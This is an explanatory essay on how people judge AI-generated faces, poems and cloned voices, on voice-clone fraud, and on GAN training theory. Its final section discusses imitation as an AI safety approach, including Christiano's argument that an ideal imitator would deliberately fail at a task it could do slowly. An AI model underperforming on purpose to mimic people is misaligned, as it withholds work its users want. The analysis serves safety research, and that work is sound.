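The effect may be specific to White faces. Miller and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment that included other groups and found that people judged about 51% of the non-White faces human, whether the faces were real or generated. About 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training photographs were White, which may have made its White faces especially convincing.

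The researchers draw on face-space theory in their explanation. The theory holds that people mentally arrange faces by how far they differ from an average face, with ordinary faces close to this average and distinctive ones further out. A generator that favors the most common features in its training data should therefore produce faces near the average.

To test this, 610 other people rated the faces on 14 attributes without knowing that any were AI-generated. The AI faces did look more average. They also looked more familiar, less memorable and better proportioned, and the judges in the first experiment had taken all three as signs of a real person. But those judges had not relied on averageness itself, and they had correctly treated attractiveness and symmetry as signs of AI. A program using the 14 ratings told AI faces from real ones with 94% accuracy.

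### How ordinary work can beat real work

The two findings suggest a shared explanation. Judges of poems and faces, like the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's chatbot games, can only go by their idea of what is typically human. A generator trained on a large collection tends to produce what is common in it. Real poems and faces are odd more often, and judges often attribute the odd ones to a machine, so the generated ones get more "human" verdicts overall.

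An invented example shows that this is enough to produce hyperrealism. Suppose readers call 65% of conventional poems human but only 40% of odd ones. If 60% of the real poems and 85% of the machine's poems are conventional, the rates are:

real poems: 0.60 × 65% + 0.40 × 40% = 55%

machine poems: 0.85 × 65% + 0.15 × 40% ≈ 61%

These rates match those that *Beauty Is Human* (2026) gives for the group told nothing about the poems' authors. That paper apparently reanalyzes the data from Porter and Machery's second experiment. The readers in the example respond only to how conventional a poem is, not to who wrote it, which puts unusual human work at a disadvantage. In the first experiment, the five poems that readers least often called human were all by human poets.

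"Conventional" has to mean close to people's idea of a poem, which may be far from what poets write. ChatGPT's poems rhymed throughout 89% of the time, compared with 40% for the real ones, and readers seemed to take rhyme as evidence of a human author. The model did well partly because its poems were closer than the real ones to what readers expected from a poet.

### What newer generators show

Evidence from faces now counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that a face seems real because it is close to the average. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, located 478 points on each of 1,200 faces. A third were real, a third came from StyleGAN2, and a third came from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Both generators' faces were closer to the average real face than real faces were. But a face's distance from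 the average did not predict whether people classified it correctly, for any combination of source, gender and race. The measure covers only face shape, so skin or lighting could still make a face look typical.

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people on Firefly's faces and found no hyperrealism. Participants classified 65% of the faces correctly and thought the AI faces stood out slightly more than the real ones. If people tend to judge ordinary-looking faces to be human, Firefly's had no advantage. However, the participants saw labeled examples before they started, and most of the faces were not White, so the newer generator may not be the reason the effect disappeared.

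How memorable a face seems evidently does not always predict how well people remember it. Miller and colleagues' raters judged AI faces less memorable than real ones, but in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, people remembered AI faces better.

Readers still sometimes judge newer models' poems human more often than real ones. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.5 the beginnings of Czech poems, asked it for another stanza, and showed 126 Czech speakers either that stanza or the one the poet had written. Readers correctly judged whether a stanza was human or AI 45.8% of the time overall and only 40.2% of the time for modern poems, so they called GPT-4.5's continuations of modern poems human roughly 20 percentage points more often than the poets' own.

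With nonsense poems, the same readers were right 51.4% of the time, and the effect disappeared. This fits the idea that readers are less likely to judge a poem human when it is hard to understand. They thought GPT-4.5's modern stanzas made much more sense than the originals (2.5 versus 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), but saw little difference between its nonsense poems and the poets' own.

Other recent tests found no clear hyperrealism. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) gave 144 students in Japan a mix of prize-winning human haiku and haiku by six AI models. The students did no better than chance with GPT-5's haiku but recognized some weaker models' work more often. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates judged poems by established poets and by a model writing under the name Naomi Efron.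 The 16 readers in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), who knew English poetry and AI writing, favored the AI poems, but the test included only 80 human poems, so the gap could be due to chance.

| Test | AI items called human | Real items called human |
|---|---|---|
| White faces, StyleGAN2 (Miller and colleagues) | 66% | 51% |
| Faces of several races, Firefly (Ivory and colleagues) | 43% | 74% |
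| English poems, ChatGPT-3.5 (Porter and Machery, second experiment) | 61% | 55% |
| Haiku, GPT-5 (Oddi and colleagues) | 53% | 52% |
| Poems by "Naomi Efron" (*Creating a digital poet*) | 52% | 54% |
| English poems, readers who know poetry (*Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*) | 54% | 43% |

In the haiku experiment, readers were more likely to call a haiku human if its wording was typical of haiku, but also if it surprised them. The typicality explanation doesn't predict the effect of surprise. Readers apparently expect human work to be somewhat surprising, at least in a form as strict as haiku.

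### Perhaps readers just liked the poems

A more favorable reading of the poetry results is that accessible poems are better liked and readers had good reason to like them. Davis thinks the real Whitman is incomparably better than ChatGPT's version, but grants that preferring the "cheery, shallow AI poem may be perfectly reasonable". He also says the choice of poets probably mattered, since few of them wrote for a mass audience. Robert Frost or Rudyard Kipling might have done better. Complaints about people's poor taste do little to reduce the importance of the result, according to a post with the same title as the paper on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024).

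Readers disliked difficult poems long before machines wrote poetry. Davis recalls an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students poems without the authors' names. The students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne but praised work by Alfred Noyes that George Orwell called "completely spurious bombast."

In poetry, hyperrealism also tends to appear where readers prefer the AI poems. The English and Czech readers liked the AI poems more and called them human more often. The students in Japan gave AI and human haiku similar ratings overall, and no model's haiku were clearly called human more often than the human-written ones. This pattern doesn't hold for faces, because people tended to call attractive ones AI.

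Porter and Machery assigned authorship labels at random, so their experiment shows that believing a poem is human makes people like it more. Liking a poem may also lead people to judge it human, but that is harder to show because no one has randomly assigned how much people like a poem. *Beauty Is Human* reports that readers called their top-rated poems human 73% of the time and the others 52%. Readers rated each poem before judging who wrote it, but they may already have guessed. Marklová and colleagues say their data can't settle the direction of causation.

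If the favorable interpretation is right, asking people whether a human or a machine wrote a poem is an indirect way to measure how much they enjoy it. A developer who wants people to enjoy poems could ask them whether they do, though the answer would still depend on who the readers are.

### What expert readers and judges notice

Expertise in poetry has not helped people much in telling whether a human or an AI wrote a poem. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers with over ten years of schooling in Chinese classical literature correctly identified the source of 51% of classical Chinese poems. Literary background made no difference in the Czech experiment either, though only eight participants were professionals. The link between liking a poem and calling it human was as strong among people who write poetry as among others.

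However, experts' preferences can differ sharply from those of other readers. In Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, writers from leading American creative-writing programs and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) followed identical instructions to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose the better passage in each human-AI pair without knowing which was AI-generated. The paper's odds ratios imply that the experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%.

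Clichés explained part of the experts' dislike. The general readers did not mark passages down for the features that led an AI detector to flag them. The experts also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, so their preference was not just individual taste. But they were judging imitations written by their peers, never their own work, and they may share the taste that writing programs teach.

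Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The experts, who had preferred the human passages, now chose the AI passage as better written 58% of the time, and the general readers chose it 70% of the time. The detector flagged only 3% of the new AI passages, compared with 97% of the earlier ones. The experts had therefore objected to the writing that the models produced from instructions, not to all machine writing.

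People familiar with AI output may be better at spotting it than people who know the art form. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who use language models daily for writing accurately identified AI non-fiction and could point to specific clues. Similarly, in *Too good to be true*, 36 "super-recognizers", people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, detected StyleGAN2's faces better than ordinary judges did. They were more likely to call a face AI if it was close to the average, a clue ordinary judges did not use. But the Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* describes their advantage as modest, and some ordinary judges beat some super-recognizers.

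### Training a model on "human" verdicts

None of these researchers trained a model on judges' verdicts about what was human, so we can only infer the effects of doing so. The invented example suggests that rewarding a model whenever a reader answered "human" would steer it away from odd poems, because readers call only 40% of them human. Once all its poems were conventional, the share judged human would rise from 61% to 65%, while the share for real poets stayed at 55%.

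Meanwhile, the machine's poems would become less like those of real poets, 40% of which are odd. When 15% of the machine's poems are odd, the total variation distance is 0.25, and the best possible judge of a single poem is right 62.5% of the time. When none are odd, the distance is 0.40 and the best judge is right 70% of the time. The model would seem more human to ordinary readers while becoming easier to detect. If it matched the real poets exactly, it would score only 55%, and the developer would see this as a step backward.

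A target like this could encourage something even narrower than the pastiche that Pease and Colton feared, since the model would imitate a popular idea of poetry rather than any poet. Readers in the haiku study rewarded some surprise, which suggests that the pressure need not always be toward blandness. The choice of target also matters, since the clichés that had put experts off became less of a problem when Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their models on authors' actual sentences rather than on readers' guesses.

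Readers' ideas of what sounds human will probably change, as Porter and Machery expect. If people come to associate neat rhyming verse with chatbots, a model trained on today's readers' judgments will start to sound like a machine.

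## Synthetic speech and cloned voices

Engineers who build speech synthesizers, programs that read text aloud, have long wanted them to sound human. They have largely succeeded with short clips. In a 2025 experiment, listeners could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. But the usual tests play single sentences to people who have no use for what they hear. A voice that passes these tests may be very useful to a fraudster and still work poorly in a screen reader or on a phone line.

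### How listeners score a voice

The standard measure is the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings of a clip's naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose five listeners give a human recording 5, 4, 5, 4 and 4, and give a synthetic version of the same sentence 4, 5, 4, 4 and 5. Both average 4.4, so the synthetic version ties with the human recording.

Researchers can also play the two versions side by side. Listeners then rate the synthetic one from −3 (much worse than the recording) to +3 (much better), and an average of 0 is a tie.

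Either kind of tie can disappear in a conversation. Take the sentence "She canceled it on Tuesday." Someone answering "When did she cancel it?" stresses "Tuesday", and someone answering "Who canceled it?" stresses "she". Both versions sound fine alone, but only one of them fits each question. Suppose the system that scored 4.4 always sounds natural on single sentences but picks an intonation that fits the conversation only 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets through a call with 40 replies without one is

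0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

About 87% of callers would hear at least one reply with the wrong intonation, and testing single sentences would never reveal the problem.

### Claims of human parity

Developers have announced several times that synthetic speech matches human speech. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (2017) described its output as "difficult to distinguish from real human speech". WellSaid Labs, which sells synthetic voices, says it achieved human parity in June 2020. Two Microsoft papers then claimed that synthetic speech had matched human speech for the first time, each under a different definition.

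*NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines human-level quality as scores that do not differ significantly from those of human recordings on the same test. To keep systems from passing merely because a test was small, the paper also sets a minimum test size and uses side-by-side ratings. When 20 judges rated each of 50 sentences, the paper's system averaged −0.01 relative to the recordings.

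That result is fairly convincing, because the same side-by-side ratings detected a small difference between the recordings and an older system, VITS. VITS had a mean opinion score of 4.49, not significantly below the recordings' 4.52, but it scored −0.19 in side-by-side ratings, which was clearly worse than the recordings. But NaturalSpeech had to match only single sentences read by one speaker, whose recordings it had trained on. Tan and colleagues left audiobooks and expressive speech for later work.

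They also let the judges exclude human recordings with a strange rhythm. With those recordings included, the system scored +0.09, slightly better than the human. Excluding them made the test harder for the system, but it also made the standard a person reading well, which people don't always do.

In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) claimed human parity in a harder task, voice cloning. Their system uses a few seconds of an unfamiliar speaker's recorded speech to read new text in that person's voice. They counted the system as reaching parity if it scored above real recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. On naturalness, 20 raters judged one clip for each of 40 speakers and scored the system an average of 0.033 points above the real recordings on a seven-point scale, which is best read as a tie.

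Raters also scored how similar each clip sounded to the sample of the speaker's voice. They gave the clones 4.61 out of 5, but gave other real recordings of the same speakers only 4.13. One explanation is that people sound a little different each time they record themselves, while a clone copies the one sample it has. Speaker-recognition software produced the opposite ranking, with similarity scores of 0.779 for the real recordings and 0.643 for the clones.

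Both papers used few listeners. Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015), in *Are we using enough listeners?*, found that naturalness tests gave stable results only with more than 30 listeners. Over 60% of the papers they checked from a 2014 speech conference used fewer than 20. Their threshold applies to mean opinion scores, though, and side-by-side ratings may need fewer listeners.

In 2026, machines were still much easier to recognize in conversation than in short clips. In *Human or Machine?*, the 2026 test of spoken dialogue, judges judged the best English system to be human less than half as often as real speakers. But listeners in another 2026 experiment, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, could not tell AI voices from human ones. A short training session changed how their brains responded to the voices but did not make them better at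 telling the two apart.

### What listeners mean by "natural"

A mean opinion score depends on the instructions and rating scale that listeners are given. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed speech papers from 2021 and 2022. Most did not report the scale's labels, the size of its steps or the instructions to listeners, and many left it unclear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality. When the researchers played the same clips with different steps and instructions, some systems' scores changed. A system that scores 4.4 in one paper may therefore be no better than one that scores 4.2 in another.

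Clearer instructions would help, but Wagner, Beskow and colleagues (2019), in *Speech Synthesis Evaluation*, object to a single standard of naturalness, which they call "a nebulous concept in general". The rating methods came from engineers who tested speech transmission, such as phone lines, and could compare the output with the clean input signal. A synthesizer has no such original to match. A skilled actor's delivery of a poem may be nearly perfect but would be absurd from someone answering a telephone inquiry.

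Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated the same synthetic speech differently depending on whether they had only listened to it or had worked on a task with a virtual character that used it. People who worked with the character did better on a memory test when it hesitated, but the hesitations made its speech sound worse, especially to them. A developer who wanted the highest quality score would have removed the hesitations.

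### Telling a cloned voice from a real one

Two studies from 2025 tested voices made with ElevenLabs software and reached quite different results. For the larger study, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans and played single clips to 300 listeners. Listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. Overall accuracy was about 64%, so the title slightly overstates the result, but listeners mistook more than a third of the clones for real voices.

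*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used 40 human voices, a clone of each, and 40 generic AI voices that did not copy anyone. Each of its three experiments had 50 British listeners. One compared human voices with generic ones, another compared human voices with clones, and the last included all three.

| Test | AI voices called human | Real voices called human |
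|---|---|---|
| Clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 39% | 67% |
| Clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 58% | 62% |
| Generic voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 41% | 81% |
| Clones, all three kinds together (Lavan and colleagues) | 70% | 72% |
| Generic voices, all three kinds together (Lavan and colleagues) | 39% | 72% |

Listeners never judged clones to be human more often than real voices, so neither study found the hyperrealism that Miller and colleagues reported for White faces. Lavan and colleagues conclude that listeners cannot tell clones from human voices. This is nearly right, but listeners in the last experiment did very slightly better than chance.

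Differences in preparation probably explain much of the gap between the studies. Barrington and colleagues made each clone from the speaker's answers to two prompts and left breaths and background noise in the real recordings. Lavan and colleagues used about four minutes of speech per clone, regenerated flawed clips, and removed breaths and noises from every clip, human or not. They argue that someone who wanted to deceive people would also screen the output. That holds for a recorded message, but screening is harder during a live call. Real callers also breathe, unlike the speakers in the edited clips. Every listener in Barrington and colleagues' study correctly identified six recordings as real, and these had audible noise, mouth clicks and "ums". A developer who wanted a clone to pass as human could add these sounds.

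Barrington and colleagues also ran a test closer to a fraudulent call, because they did not tell the listeners that any voices might be AI. The 304 participants heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical participant said "same" for 100% of pairs from one real speaker, 83% of pairs with a real speaker and that speaker's clone, and 11% of pairs with two similar-sounding people. But the participants did not know the speakers. A mother who hears a clone of her son's voice has known his voice for years, though she may also be frightened and in a hurry.

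Barrington and colleagues suggest asking callers open-ended questions to detect a cloned voice, because listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% on scripted clips and 77% on unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers could not separate the effect of length from the effect of unscripted speech. The advice is sensible, but none of the listeners talked to a clone.

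A voice may not need to pass as human to be trusted. Lavan and colleagues asked listeners how trustworthy each voice sounded before telling them that some were AI. The generic AI voices scored 58 out of 100 and the human voices 54, although listeners later recognized most of the generic ones as AI.

### Who benefits from a humanlike voice

The strongest case for voice cloning is that it can help people who are losing the ability to speak. Software can use old recordings to give them a synthetic version of their own voice, and its resemblance to the original is part of its value to them. Chen and colleagues mention people with ALS, a nerve disease, or aphasia, a language disorder, as possible beneficiaries.

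Wagner and colleagues sketch what listeners probably need from a range of other applications. An audiobook for leisure should be slow and expressive, and a navigation system should be loud, clear and on time. A screen reader has to stay intelligible at high speed. According to research they cite, blind users often preferred an older, artificial-sounding kind of synthesis because it was easier to understand at those speeds. A developer who judged a screen reader by how human it sounded could therefore make it worse for blind users.

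Fraudsters need a voice that passes as human, and often as a particular person. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, a political consultant, Steven Kramer, was behind the call, and a magician made the audio for $150 with a service that cost as little as $5 a month. US regulators fined Kramer $6 million and the telephone company $1 million.

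The total cost of voice fraud is hard to establish. The FBI linked $893 million of reported losses in 2025 to AI, and older adults lost $352 million of that, according to AARP, an American organization for older people. But the losses that clearly involved cloned voices were much smaller. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the total was investment fraud. Businesses lost more than $30 million to email schemes that used AI-written messages and cloned voices, about 1% of the $3 billion the FBI counted for all business email fraud. iTnews also reports that families lost over $5 million to "distress scams", in which the caller uses the cloned voice of a relative who supposedly needs money.

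The real losses could be much higher, because these figures include only cases that someone reported and connected with AI. A victim who never suspects the voice has no reason to mention AI, so better clones could make the official number fall. The FBI's totals for scams by people posing as government officials combine those that used AI voice messages with those that used ordinary texts. MeriTalk (2026) reports that complaints about these scams rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses from $406 million to $798 million.

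### A proposal to make AI voices sound robotic

In January 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed that talking machines should not sound human. Their essay, reposted on Schneier on Security as *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, argues that people need to know whether they are talking to a person or to "a robot with an agenda set by the person who controls it". Schneier and Raghavan think labels won't work, because AI speech comes in too many forms and a clip may last only a second, so they want the sound itself to identify the speaker as a machine.

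Their tool is a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks their voices in the 1960s television series *Doctor Who*. It multiplies the voice signal by a steady low tone. Multiplying two tones produces two new ones, at the sum and the difference of their frequencies:

cos(a) × cos(b) = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b).

A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz also contains overtones at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on. Modulation at 30 Hz turns each of these frequencies into a pair, at 170 and 230 Hz, 370 and 430 Hz, and so on. The new frequencies are not whole-number multiples of the voice's pitch, so the result sounds metallic. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20%, which leaves much of the original voice in the mix. The effect takes little computing power and works in real time. They produced their examples with a 50-line program that Anthropic's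 Claude wrote.

Schneier and Raghavan concede that criminals would leave the modulator out, but they expect most AI speech to come from large companies, which could adopt a standard. That would help with an automated call center, where the company doesn't want to break the law but might be happy for callers to assume they had reached a person.

The rule would not help against voice clones and could make them more dangerous. One reader of the essay argued that it would protect people only from honest companies and leave them more vulnerable to criminals. Lavan and colleagues' results give this some support. Listeners called 58% of the clones human when the only other voices were real people, but 70% when the more obviously artificial generic voices were also present. Different people took part in each test, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, people who get used to robotic AI voices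 may well become less suspicious of an AI voice that sounds normal.

Schneier and Raghavan say that ring modulation does not affect intelligibility, but some readers who listened to their samples disagreed. One with slightly impaired hearing found the stronger version almost too garbled to understand, and several thought it sounded like a bad connection. The modulation is meant to show that the voice is AI, so it fails if callers blame the phone line. A few blog comments aren't enough to settle this, but researchers could play modulated speech over a phone and measure both how much people understand and whether they realize that it is AI.

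The proposal is also too broad as written. It applies to companies that provide voice synthesis "in any form", which would include a company that restores a patient's lost voice. The patient chooses their own words, so a robotic voice would mislead listeners into thinking an AI was talking. An exception for people who speak through a synthesizer would fix this without weakening the main idea, but the rule would then depend on who was talking, which nobody can tell from the audio.

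Other readers preferred that a bot introduce itself as a bot, or that the law forbid it to deny being one. An announcement doesn't make speech harder to follow or change how an audiobook's narration sounds. However, it protects only people who hear the beginning of the call, whereas a robotic sound would also identify the voice as synthetic in a short clip that someone cut out and shared.

### Voices that match the machine

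Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, raises a different objection, that humanlike voices mislead people about what a device can do. In *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (2019), Moore observes that people rarely hold natural conversations with voice assistants and instead fall back on a few fixed phrases for a few tasks. A human voice encourages them to overestimate how much the device understands, and when the device fails, they don't know what they can say to it.

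Moore connects this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Moore attributes the unease to conflicting cues, such as a mechanical face with a human voice. *Whither the Priors for (Vocal) Interactivity?* (2022) concludes that a device's weakest ability should set the limit for the rest. A device that understands only simple commands should not sound like someone who understands everything. Moore would match the voice's pitch and resonance to the device's size, its tone to the device's material, and the complexity of its sentences to the device's intelligence. The principle that "it is better to be a good machine than a bad person" comes from the title of a book by Bruce Balentine.

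Both of Moore's papers are short position papers, and the experiments that Wagner and colleagues review had mixed results. Some listeners preferred a robot with a robotic voice, but in another study people preferred human voices for complex tasks, perhaps because older synthetic speech took more effort to understand.

Moore was also writing about assistants that could do very little. Systems in 2026 can discuss almost any subject, so a fluent voice is less misleading about their abilities. The mismatch now has more to do with feelings than with vocabulary. Lavan and colleagues warn that people may overshare with a humanlike voice, or trust it too much, because they credit it with human empathy. Moore's rule could cover this if designers treated a sympathetic tone as a claim about the machine's abilities.

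The rule would allow a machine to use a human voice if it could do everything the voice suggested. Schneier and Raghavan would still want it to sound robotic, since a capable machine can serve someone else's interests just as well as a limited one.

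## Imitation as a training objective

Chatbots, music programs and voice cloners are usually judged after training, but a generative adversarial network, or GAN, includes the judging in training. One program produces imitations, another classifies them as real or fake, and training changes the first program until the second does no better than chance. StyleGAN2 is a GAN, and people took its White faces for real more often than actual photographs.

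Some AI safety researchers recommend training AI to imitate humans because a machine that does only what a person would do should be no more dangerous than a person. But few imitations are perfect, so much of the disagreement about this approach is over what an imperfect imitator would do.

### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared two neural networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator (the counterfeiter) turns random numbers into an item such as a picture of a face. The discriminator (the police) receives an item and estimates the probability that it is real.

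Training alternates between the two. The discriminator gets a batch of real items and a batch of generated ones, and the training software adjusts it to raise this score:

average of log D(real item) + average of log(1 − D(generated item)),

where D is the discriminator's output. The software then leaves the discriminator alone and adjusts the generator to lower the same score. The generator never receives a real picture. All it gets is information about which small changes to its output would make the discriminator more likely to answer "real".

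Early in training, the generated pictures are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and small changes to them barely affect the score. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training the generator to raise log D(generated item) instead, which has the same end point but gives a much stronger signal at the start.

A discriminator that can only guess whether a sample is real outputs ½ every time. Its score is then log ½ + log ½, or about −1.386 with natural logarithms, and no generator can push the best discriminator's score below that.

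### What the ideal generator minimizes

For any given generator, the best possible discriminator answers

D = p(real) / (p(real) + p(generated)),

where the two p's are the item's probabilities among real and generated items. Take the messages that differ only in typing errors, which humans make in 30% of messages and the machine in 10%. The best discriminator gives a message with an error a 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75% chance of being human, and a message without one a 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 44% chance. Its score is about −1.321, which is 0.065 better than guessing.

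Half of that advantage, 0.032, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the human and machine messages. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the same relation holds for every generator:

best discriminator's score = −log 4 + 2 × (Jensen-Shannon divergence).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is built on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of one distribution, P, from another, Q. For each outcome, the probability under P is multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's, and the KL divergence is the sum of these products. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the KL divergences of P and Q from their average. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and log 2 if they have no outcomes in common, which is about 0.693 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

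The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information that a single item gives about its source. It resembles the total variation distance, which determines the best judge's accuracy, but it also reflects how confident the judge can be in each answer. The two measures can therefore rank imitations differently.

A generator trained against a perfect discriminator does best by reproducing the real distribution exactly, including its flaws. If a tenth of the real photographs are out of focus, a tenth of the ideal generator's pictures will be too, and a generator that made only sharp pictures would score worse.

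The proof assumes that the generator can produce any distribution and that the discriminator is always at its best. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) likewise states that GAN training minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence only in this idealized setting. Real training falls short of this setting. Fully training the discriminator before each change to the generator would take too much computing power, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between the two networks, training each for one step at a time.

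### A machine with only one kind of melody

Suppose people write ten equally common kinds of melody, and a machine writes only one of the ten, but writes it perfectly. A judge knows this but not which kind the machine writes. After hearing one melody, the judge can only guess who wrote it and is right half the time, because as far as the judge knows, each kind is as likely to come from the machine as from a person.

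The judge could instead hear two melodies from the same source. The machine's two are always of the same kind, but a person's two match only one time in ten. A judge who answers "machine" whenever they match correctly identifies every machine and 90% of the people, for an average accuracy of 95%. With three melodies, the average rises to 99.5%.

In many discrimination tests, judges assess one finished work at a time, so the tests would largely miss this fault, as Pachet and Roy warned.

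A GAN's discriminator has an advantage over this judge because it receives the generator's output throughout training and can learn which kind of melody to reject. But the generator can then switch to another kind until the discriminator catches up, and this cycle may repeat without the generator ever learning all ten. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator could lose its variety if it was trained too much between discriminator updates. They called this "the Helvetica scenario", and researchers now call it mode collapse.

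*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) tests the remedy that the melodies suggest. Its discriminator looks at two or more items from the same source and gives one verdict on the set, since a lack of variety is easier to see across several items than in one. The change affects only the discriminator's input and adds little computation. In one test, the real data formed 25 separate clusters, and a generator trained against a discriminator that saw two points at a time reproduced all 25. Researchers who test music on people could do something similar by playing each listener several pieces from one source.

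### How little variety a generator can get away with

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that even the best discriminator of a given size can fail to detect mode collapse, so poor training need not be the cause.

A generator could store a large random sample of real pictures and output one of them each time. Any particular discriminator would give these pictures about the same average score as real pictures in general, just as an opinion poll comes close to the views of the whole population. A network with a limited number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) can act as only so many meaningfully different discriminators. With a large enough sample, the average scores would therefore be close for all of them at once, and none could tell the stored pictures from real pictures in general more than slightly better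 than by guessing. The generator would still be unable to produce any picture outside its sample.

The stock of pictures needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator. For a million parameters and a margin of 0.1, the formula gives more than a billion pictures, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constants. A billion pictures is "little variety" only compared with something like human faces, which can differ in endless combinations of features, expression and lighting. Training the discriminator on more real pictures doesn't help, because its size is the limit.

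This result shows only that a generator could succeed with a limited stock of pictures. To find out whether real generators do, Arora and Zhang's *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) used the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, if a generator can make N equally likely pictures, a batch of about √N will often contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang used software to pick out the most similar pairs in each batch, then checked those pairs for duplicates by eye.

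Batches of about 400 faces from DCGAN, a well-known face generator at the time, contained a near-duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that DCGAN could produce no more than about 160,000 (400²) different faces. It had learned from more than 200,000 photographs, so its output was less varied than its training data, although it wasn't simply copying the photographs. Another network made the most realistic pictures of common objects and animals, but a batch of just 50 of its car pictures was enough to turn up a duplicate, which implies only about 2,500 different cars.

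Variety grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before leveling off, much as the theory suggests. Newer generators may be far more varied than these old systems, but the cars show that people can't judge how varied a generator's output is from how realistic it looks.

Arora and colleagues extend the point to human judges. If human vision works like a neural network of moderate size, a generator could produce pictures that all look real to people without having learned the true distribution.

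### A robot that can stack blocks only slowly

A generator whose outputs vary little can still produce some of what humans produce. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an imitator that can't do the main thing the human does.

Christiano first describes the advantages of a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and does it. A copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. It could also do more than an unaided person, because the user could get help from other AI systems while demonstrating a task.

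Suppose a person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5% of the time. The robot can also stack the blocks, but only by taking ten seconds, and it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would prefer the slow success. But the person never stacks them slowly, so a slow success distinguishes the robot from the person. Christiano argues that on many natural definitions of mimicry, the best way for the robot to mimic the person is to fail every time.

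Whether this is right depends on how one measures the difference between robot and human. The table compares a robot that always fails, one that fails as often as the person does, and one that never fails. Lower numbers mean a closer imitation.

| Measure | Always fails | Fails 5% of the time | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of robot from human | 3.00 nats | infinite | infinite |
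| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.593 nats | 0.658 nats | 0.693 nats |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Best judge's accuracy from one try | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |

Christiano's conclusion is clearest with the KL divergence. If the robot always fails, it always does something that the person does 5% of the time, so the divergence is log(1 / 0.05) ≈ 3.00. If it ever succeeds slowly, it does something the person never does, so the calculation divides by zero and the divergence is infinite.

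For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of the person and the always-failing robot is 47.5% fast successes and 52.5% failures. This gives

½ × [0.95 × log(0.95 / 0.475) + 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.525)] + ½ × log(1 / 0.525) ≈ 0.593.

For the robot that fails 5% of the time, the figure is 0.95 × log 2 ≈ 0.658. A perfectly trained GAN would therefore also favor failure, but by a small margin, since both robots' figures are close to the maximum of 0.693.

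The total variation distance is the same for both robots, because it stays at 0.95 for any failure rate from 5% to 100%. Christiano writes that always failing makes the robot as hard as possible to tell from the person. That is true for a judge who sees one try, but a robot that fails only 5% of the time is just as hard to tell from the person.

The robot that never fails comes last, or ties for last, on all the measures, even though it is the one most people would want.

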